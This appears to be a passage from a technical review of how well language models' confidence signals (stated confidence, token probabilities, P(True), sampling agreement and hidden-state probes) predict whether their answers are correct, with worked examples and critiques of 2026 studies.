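Software has to extract the number from the reply, whatever the format, and extraction errors can produce false findings. The first version of Cacioli's study reported an unusually low AUROC of 0.53 for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The software had entered a confidence of 50 whenever it found no number, which happened in 980 of 1,500 replies. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.80.

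Research on stated confidence goes back to 2022, when Lin and colleagues showed that a model could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a chat model for its confidence could work better than using its token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues soon qualified this result. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that broader evaluations found that models were systematically overconfident, that the prompt had a large effect, and that no way of asking was best everywhere.

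### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

That average combines errors in opposite directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging ready-made answers, about half of which were false. On science questions and on reading passages from the SAT, a college entrance exam, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard–easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff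 described it in people in 1977.

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If unusable replies were most common on the hardest puzzles, the results for the remaining 86 understate the models' overconfidence.

To vary difficulty alone, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the true probability:

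P = Σ Sᵢqᵢ

The sum runs over every age i that the guess covers. Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a person has reached 98, and the chance of death is 30% at 98, 32% at 99 and 35% at 100. A guess that the person will die at 99, give or take one year, has a 69% chance of being right (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.68 × 0.35). A model that states 80% is therefore 11 percentage points overconfident on this question, which an ordinary test could not show about a single answer.

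For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% against a true 92.0%. The size of the effect varied greatly between models:

| | True probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
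| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

The slope in the last column is how many points overconfidence rises when the best achievable probability falls by one point. It is about 0 if confidence follows difficulty closely and about 1 if confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so the answers in all four rows were nearly optimal. The models differed mainly in whether they stated much lower confidence for a one-year margin than for a 20-year one.

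The simplest explanation of the hard–easy effect is regression to the mean. Suppose that stated confidence c responds to the true probability q, but only partly:

c = m + b(q − m)

Here b is the strength of the response, between 0 and 1, and m is the probability at which confidence happens to be correct. Overconfidence is then

c − q = (1 − b)(m − q)

The gap between stated confidence and the true probability of a correct answer is positive when that probability is below m and negative when it is above m. In LifeEval, the true probability rises by 82.4 points from the smallest margin to the largest, and stated confidence rises by 46.3, so the slope b is about 0.56. A straight line through the two results puts m at about 66%. On this account, the same models would look overconfident on a test with 50% accuracy and underconfident on one with 90%. This explains the pattern in people and models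 without assuming a desire to appear competent.

Michael and colleagues don't think this explains all of the overconfidence. A model may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that the knowledge is missing, and training on human ratings may reward a confident tone. LifeEval is also a narrow test, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

Sorting questions by observed accuracy can create a false hard–easy effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 70% for every answer, and a researcher labels the questions it got wrong as "hard". The model then appears 70 points overconfident on hard questions and 30 points underconfident on easy ones. LifeEval avoids this because the margin sets the difficulty in advance.

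Stated confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty harms reliability more than resolution. If b stays the same on new questions, a rule that spreads the stated values further apart can correct them. Such a rule cannot help Claude Haiku 3 on LifeEval, because its confidence hardly varies with difficulty.

### Confidence and commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer more than the answer's chance of being right. The experiment has two phases:

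1. The model answers a question and then, in a separate step, states its confidence. The prompt doesn't mention the second phase.
2. The model sees its answer again and chooses whether to commit to it or to reply "I don't know". If it commits, the answer supposedly goes to a user.

Confidence from the first phase can predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model later committed to it. Kumaran measured each kind of prediction with AUROC and took the difference, the decision–truth gap:

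gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Four models without step-by-step reasoning answered two question sets. When the models chose a verbal label, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. The median gap for token confidence was 0.02. Four reasoning models answered four question sets, and the gap for their stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

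A positive gap alone proves little. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 60% for the other half, and exactly 90% and 60% of those answers, respectively, are correct. The model abstains whenever its confidence is 60%. Its stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70 because many of the answers given 60% confidence are right. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.30, even though the stated confidence is perfectly reliable.

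In this rival reading, the number is the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and the model passes when that estimate falls below a threshold. The earlier experiments by Kumaran and colleagues support the threshold idea. Confidence predicted passing much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Artificially strengthening Gemma 3's internal confidence signal made it pass less often, and weakening the signal made it pass more often.

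Kumaran therefore tried to remove the information about correctness from stated confidence and examine the remainder. The analysis used token confidence to represent the model's evidence for its answer, fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from it, and subtracted the prediction. If stated confidence were only this evidence plus random reporting errors, the remainder should predict neither correctness nor the decision. With verbal labels, the remainder predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When the analysis instead predicted token confidence from stated confidence and subtracted that prediction, the remainder predicted both, with median AUROCs of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

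This result counts against a threshold account in which the errors affect only the report. It is weaker evidence against an account in which the model misjudges its chance of being right and uses that misjudgment in both the report and the decision. Such an error would remain after the subtraction and predict the decision without predicting correctness, just as a separate readiness to commit would. The test also depends on how well token confidence captures the evidence. In reasoning models, token confidence captures it poorly, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two.

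Evidence from inside one model, Gemma 4, favors a separate component. A probe of the activations just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later pass, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. The model had not yet seen the prompt that offered the choice to pass. Kumaran shifted the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence but not with token confidence, and this changed how often the model passed.

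On either reading, a user should not take "90%" as the probability that the answer is right. In the eight combinations without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence for correctness was only between 0.51 and 0.68. A user can still learn from past answers how often those marked 90% are right, but this cannot make up for the poor resolution of the stated confidence. A model's tendency to stand by an answer is not independent confirmation of its stated confidence, because the two share much of the same information, including some unrelated to correctness.

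### A shared sense of difficulty

Even the part of a model's confidence that tracks correctness may reveal little about that model. It might reflect gaps in the model's own knowledge, or only how hard a question is for language models in general. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models on six benchmarks to distinguish these two possibilities.

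Moran and Whiting asked models for yes-or-no judgments, mostly before the models tried to answer the questions. In one prompt, they asked whether the model could answer without a paragraph of background. Some models reply yes much more readily than others, so two models that rank the questions identically can still reply differently to many of them. To allow for this, they used tetrachoric correlation. The method assumes each model has a hidden rating for every question and replies yes when the rating exceeds the model's own threshold. It uses the replies to estimate how strongly the hidden ratings of two models correlate. Factor analysis then shows how much of the variation a few common scales can explain.

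A single scale explained about 55% of the variation in the hidden ratings on general-knowledge questions adapted from the benchmark SQuAD. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in their thresholds. The common scale was weaker on exam and legal questions. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

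They also compared the models in pairs. When one model says it can answer a question and the other says it can't, the first should do better if its confidence reflects its own ability. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is zero if confidence is unrelated to which model does better. It averaged only 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions, and this small effect disappeared between models of similar accuracy.

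One mathematics benchmark had an average of 0.072, but this apparent exception came from pairs in which only one model was trained to reason. The reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could, so they were reporting the result of an attempt rather than predicting it.

For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked one or two models the same confidence question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's errors better than that model's own 20 replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on the general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.75 using the average of all the models and 0.62 using Haiku's own replies.

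If two models both state lower confidence on harder questions, that doesn't show which model to trust on a given question, just as knowing each island's climate wouldn't show which forecaster to trust in Hamill and Juras's example. These results give little support for sending each question to the most confident model, as some systems do.

This evidence is limited because a single yes or no is a coarse measure that could miss real self-knowledge. A number given after an answer may contain more information. The yes-or-no judgments do seem to lose some information, since a simple statistical classifier that counted features such as hedging words in the model's reasoning predicted errors better than the model's repeated judgments did on three of the six benchmarks.

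### Ratings of effort and ability

Asking models about more than their confidence may help predict whether they completed a task correctly. *Beyond Confidence* had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate seven aspects of each attempt from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task took, their ability to do it, and how pleasant it was. It treated high effort ratings as a sign of failure.

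The best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, on average, depending on the type of model and task difficulty. This comparison is biased toward the alternatives because confidence was one of the seven candidates, so the best of them could not do worse than confidence on the same data.

The result for effort alone is more convincing. Averaged over the models, effort had the highest resolution and the lowest reliability term of the seven, on both standard and hard tasks. The resolution result matters more. Effort ratings are not probabilities, so the researchers had to rescale them to calculate a reliability term, and the size of that term depends partly on how they did so.

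Effort was most predictive on tasks that require reasoning. Ability and confidence were more often the best predictors on tasks that mainly require recall, perhaps because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Larger models gave lower effort ratings on the same tasks. This suggests that the ratings reflect the model as well as the task, although *Beyond Confidence* leaves open whether they involve real self-monitoring.

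The study then let models pass on hard tasks after reflecting on one of these aspects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it was allowed to pass, 32.2% of the answers it gave were right. This rose to 35.2% when it was prompted to consider its confidence first, and to 39.4% when prompted to consider effort. Gemini 3 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.0% even with the effort prompt, because it rarely passed on questions it would have got wrong. Yet its ratings before the task helped predict its errors.

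### Willingness to guess

So a model can have informative confidence and still guess too often. Whether it should guess depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and a pass scores zero, answering has a higher expected score than passing only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if k is 1 and 75% if k is 3. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is better than passing whenever the model has any chance of being right.

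The threshold below which a model declines to answer can greatly change how many mistakes it makes. Model B from the earlier examples was right on 540 of the 600 answers it marked 95% and 160 of the 400 it marked 60%. If it declines only when its stated confidence is below 50%, it answers everything and makes 300 mistakes. If it declines below 75%, it makes 60 mistakes but gives up 160 right answers. Its reliability and resolution are the same in both cases because its confidence in each answer doesn't change.

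The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Model B's rate is 100% with the lower threshold and 13% (60 out of 460) with the higher one.

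Artificial Analysis scores accuracy separately, because a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess at the rest. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on this test, but that rank doesn't show how often Astra guesses.

The hallucination rate doesn't show how well a model recognizes its own errors either. A model could get a low rate by passing mainly on questions it would have got wrong, or by also passing on many it would have got right. To distinguish these, an evaluator would have to make the model answer the questions it passed on, as *Beyond Confidence* did. Guessing less can still improve a model's overall rating. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's gains on the firm's general index partly to lower hallucination, which counts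 toward the index separately from accuracy.

Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they withdraw answers. In Kumaran's experiment, the four models without reasoning were right on 54% to 65% of one set of factual questions, but they withdrew between 9% and 72% of their answers. Cacioli compared 20 models on two other tests. The first asked them to keep or withdraw each answer, and the second asked them to state their confidence in their answers to MMLU questions. How well a model's choices separated right answers from wrong ones in the first test did not predict how well its stated confidence separated them in the second. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the first test, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 in the second. The two tests used different questions, so the format may not be the only reason for the mismatch.

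### Newer models

Calibration studies usually appear well after the models they test, but Cacioli's data, from March and April 2026, include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.50 for the very small Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural science, at about 0.66 for each. The models were least accurate on the applied subjects, so difficulty doesn't explain this pattern in any simple way.

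Newer models often had a higher AUROC, but the reasons differed. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mostly because Gemma 4 made fewer confident errors, not because it stated lower confidence when it was wrong. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had answered wrongly with a confidence of 70 or more. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was less than 3 points lower than Gemma 3's.

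Claude Opus improved in the other way between versions 4.1 and 4.5, as its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80. The newer version corrected only 35% of its predecessor's confident errors, but its confidence in the remaining errors was 8 points lower. Some fall would be likely by chance, because Cacioli selected questions on which the older model had been unusually confident. But the same selection method showed no fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 8 points.

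In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on open math problems. The model selected 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and stated a probability of success for each. After an audit removed 13, it attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they were somewhat useful for deciding which problems to try first.

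An AUROC of 0.714 doesn't measure how reliable the probabilities were, and the way the model chose the problems makes overconfidence likely. If its estimates contain random errors, a rule that keeps only those above 50% will keep many that are too high and discard many that are too low. Even a model whose estimates were correct on average over all conjectures would then solve fewer of the selected ones than it predicted.

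## Confidence read from token probabilities, repeated answers and hidden states

An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, by using the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, the variation in its answers when a question is repeated, or its internal activations. All three can help predict whether an answer is right.

### The probability of a wording

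Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Every extra token lowers the product, so a long answer gets a low probability even when each word was nearly certain. Token confidence therefore usually corrects for length by taking the geometric mean over the T tokens:

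token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

In the example, this is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that the correction has had some practical success but little theoretical justification. The corrected scores no longer behave like probabilities. If a model has only two possible answers, each with four tokens and a probability of 0.5, both get a score of 0.84, and the scores add up to 1.68 instead of 1.

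Even without the correction, the product is the probability of a wording, not of its being true. Suppose a model always names George Washington as the first US president, but writes "Washington" in 40% of its replies, "George Washington" in 35% and a longer phrase in 25%. Every reply is right, yet no wording has a probability above 40%. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave such paraphrases as a reason not to expect calibrated probabilities for free-text answers. The probability can also be too high, as when a model repeats a common misconception in the same words every time and so gives those words a probability near 1.

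Lettered options avoid the problem of paraphrase because each answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of questions in this format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made its accuracy and calibration much worse. Comparing the listed options is evidently easier for a model than judging whether any of them is right.

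### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues then put free-text answers into a similar format. After the model answers, they show it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token for "true". With this method, "Washington" and a longer phrase with the same meaning can both score 0.95.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated when it contained 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so recalibration could have provided most of their benefit. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped considerably on short answers, but less on programs and worked mathematics.

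Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question to get the training labels. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. A model could achieve this score by learning which questions are generally hard, so the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which is modest evidence for the individual self-knowledge that Moran and Whiting mostly failed to find.

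### Agreement in meaning

Sampling the model repeatedly deals with paraphrase more directly. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used a second language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, rescaled so that the group probabilities add up to 1. If the token probabilities are hidden, P(c) can instead be the share of the ten answers that fall in group c. This worked about as well.

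Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, giving Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The sampling agreement for Canberra is 70%, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If all three wrong answers were Sydney, the agreement would still be 70%, but the entropy would fall to 0.61 because the errors would be less scattered. Entropy is not on a probability scale, so an evaluator has to map it to probabilities before calculating REL.

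Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets and found an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy that counted every wording as a different answer scored 0.69, so grouping answers by meaning made a large difference. P(True) scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.69.

The grouping can go wrong, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" for a question that needed only the year. A deeper limit is that checking for agreement catches only arbitrary errors, because a model that has learned a mistake from its training data may repeat it in all ten answers.

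Agreement also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) raised the temperature in steps for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, agreement fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. An agreement of 66% therefore doesn't mean a 66% chance of being right, and a correction fitted at one temperature may fail at another.

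### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token by a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe turns one such list, h, into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on earlier answers. If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.3, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and p would be 0.69. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate probe of this kind for each layer and reports that more complicated probes did no better. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses an even simpler method, computing a single direction from fifty graded examples instead of training a classifier.

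Training a probe on graded answers fits its output to observed frequencies, so it tends to be reliable on similar questions from the start. But *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states represent. For example, it might learn from the grades that questions about obscure people are hard. Such a probe can still give good forecasts, so a probe's success does not prove that the model "knows" whether it is right.

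The signals differ in what they require:

| Signal | Access | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short extra prompt |
| Sampling agreement | Text | About ten answers per question, and grouping |
| Probe | Hidden states | Labeled past answers for training, then almost none |

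### One answer in different contexts

Token confidence depends on the text before the answer, and changing that text can change whether token confidence looks better or worse than stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, studied five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets (20 settings). Their prompt asked for a short guess and the probability that it was right. They then kept each guess, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and recalculated the guess's token confidence with different text in front of it.

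Token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 when only the bare question preceded the guess and 0.757 when the original prompt did. It was higher with the original prompt in all 20 settings. Stated confidence was the same in both comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.702, so it appears to separate right from wrong answers better than token confidence if a researcher uses the bare question, but worse if they use the original prompt.

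Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because chat models often reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer mainly reflects the answer's format. The effect on AUROC was much smaller when the models chose among lettered options, which fits this explanation.

The average token confidence also rose, from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt. It was usually too low in the first context and always too high in the second, so which context gave the lower ECE depended on how many answers were right. The average ECE was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308), but ECE changed a lot in individual settings. In 8 of the 20 settings, changing the context reversed whether token confidence or stated confidence had the lower ECE, and the 95% intervals supported all eight reversals.

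Recalibration does not remove the difference. When Kim and Kang recalibrated token confidence separately in each context, the Brier score was 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. UNC is the same because the answers and grades are the same, and recalibration brings REL close to zero, so the gap of 0.026 must be almost entirely a difference in resolution. Applying one context's correction to the other raised the Brier score by 0.05 to 0.15 on average, depending on the method and direction.

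No context is neutral, so Kim and Kang advise measuring token confidence in the context where someone will use it. If a model scores its own answer before giving it, that context is the prompt that produced the answer.

### Scoring the same answer

Kim and Kang also say that in any such comparison, the token score, the stated confidence and the grade must concern the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" with 80% confidence, but an evaluator calculates the token probability of the reference answer, "Canberra". That probability is likely to be low, and the grade is "wrong", so the low token confidence seems to have revealed the error. But the evaluator needed the answer key to calculate it, and no user would have the key.

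In the experiment, scoring the reference answer instead of the model's own answer raised the AUROC of token confidence from 0.757 to 0.783 with the original prompt. It also lowered the average score from 0.732 to 0.273, which made any ECE calculated from it meaningless.

The same rule matters for stated confidence, because a model's rating of the reference answer cannot substitute for its rating of what it actually wrote. When Kim and Kang gave the models other answers to rate, a correct reference answer received only 6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. On trivia questions, choosing between two accepted forms of the correct answer changed the stated confidence by 11 points on average.

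### Three signals on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among sampled answers and probes of hidden states, and fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in advance. They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual recall questions and three sets of mathematics questions. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, split into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

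They first checked whether stated confidence survives a change of format. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the answers similarly. The researchers had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats, and none came close:

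| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |

In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 67%. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher. The stated numbers clustered near 100, which partly explains the low correlations, since a signal that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything, but it does not explain why labels and passing agreed so little.

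For the decomposition, Ghosh and colleagues used the 842 test questions that had all three signals. The stated confidence here comes from the labels, not the numbers. The researchers assigned each label a fixed probability and then calibrated the result for each combination of model and question set. The models were right on 28% of these questions, so UNC is 0.202. In this table, the skill scores follow from the published Brier scores:

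| | ECE | REL | RES | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but half the resolution of sampling agreement. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied the 842 questions, it never exceeded 50% after calibration, so it behaved much like Model A in the earlier examples. Ghosh and colleagues had wrongly predicted that sampling agreement would have the lowest ECE.

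Much of the good result for stated confidence comes from the calibration step. If 87% of the raw numbers on these questions were 90 or higher, as in the study as a whole, they averaged at least 78 and had an ECE of at least 0.50.

Chance could account for the remaining REL. With 842 answers, a perfectly calibrated forecast has an expected REL of about 0.002 if its values fill ten bins, and about 0.001 if they fill only the five bins below 50%. Stated confidence, at 0.0017, lies between these figures, and the probe's 0.0022 is close to them. Sampling agreement, at 0.0081, is probably miscalibrated. Recalibration could remove that error, but it could not improve the resolution of stated confidence. Chance inflates RES by similar amounts, far less than the 0.032 gap between the two signals.

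The resolution values may still be too high, for the same reason as in Hamill and Juras's island example. The ten combinations of model and question set differed in difficulty, and calibrating each one separately builds its difficulty into the forecast. This calibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because both then reflected the differences in difficulty. Some of the resolution in the table therefore comes from knowing which combination an answer belonged to, so the differences between the signals are better evidence than the values themselves.

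### What the Qwen probes detected

Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual, rather than whether its answer was right. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They were in effect a substitute for sampling agreement, and kept about four-fifths of its resolution without requiring ten answers.

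Part of that success may come from the wording of the questions. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the words of each question and compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. The probe did not beat the word classifier in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 on factual recall.

That earliest layer was on average 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. The result for the word classifier undermines the 7% figure as evidence that models detect missing knowledge almost at once. The difference in depth is also uncertain. The preregistered test was borderline, and the clearer result came from a finer analysis that the researchers designed after seeing the borderline one. Without the set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the gap shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points.

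### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

If hidden states carry more information about correctness than stated confidence does, the model may be failing to report something it represents internally. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state.

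The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions, u and v, align:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the probe for accuracy and the probe for stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer. At their best, the probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

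A low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Probes for related abilities can also be nearly perpendicular. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.007 between a probe for the model's verdict on a particular answer and a probe for how reliably the model could retrieve the answer.

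Miao and Ungar therefore also removed whole sets of directions. After they deleted the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. When they instead deleted the directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. This is stronger evidence that the two signals are largely separate, although they overlap somewhat, with correlations of up to 0.40 between the best-matched combinations of directions.

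Pushing the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along the direction for stated confidence raised the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 18%.

Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because models fail to read out knowledge they have. Their experiment does not fully establish this, because their accuracy probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. It may have picked up signs of a hard question that were linked to accuracy only by the grades used to train the probe. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that stated confidence is not just token probability put into words. In Gemma 3 27B, several measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while hidden states just after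 the answer explained 38%.

The prompt also changed the relationship. When Miao and Ungar asked only for confidence, the average direction from low to high confidence had a similarity of up to 0.26 with the average direction from low to high accuracy. When they asked for confidence and a solution together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything. The request for a solution may have caused the change, but completed reasoning cannot have. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that stated confidence improves when a model reasons first.

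### Larger models and better-trained probes

The advantage of probes over stated confidence depends on the model. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on thousands of graded forecasts of news events and compared them with the probabilities that three models stated:

| | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
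| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The ECE columns favor the probes because the probes were trained on graded outcomes, while the stated probabilities were not adjusted. AUROC is the fairer comparison because rescaling doesn't affect it. By AUROC, the probe had no advantage in Eternis-Forecaster, the only one of the three models trained specifically for forecasting.

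The probe led by about 0.1 in the two GLM models, but some of the reasoning it read already contained an answer or a probability. Without those cases, the lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval just included zero.

Sampling agreement has a better record on resolution than stated confidence and P(True). It also beat the probes in Ghosh and colleagues' study and the hidden-state classifier in Farquhar and colleagues', but the probes learned to predict consistency and the classifier had only 400 training questions per set. A probe trained on thousands of graded answers is a stronger competitor. On competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.75 for token confidence, but they did not compare it with sampling agreement.

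No signal is permanently more reliable than the others, because an evaluator with enough graded answers from the same setting can recalibrate any of them. The raw values of stated confidence, token confidence and sampling agreement shift with the prompt, the context and the temperature. A probe starts out more reliable only because it is trained on data that show which answers were correct.

Some of these results also hold for larger models. Context affected token confidence at least as much in the four bigger models that Kim and Kang tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

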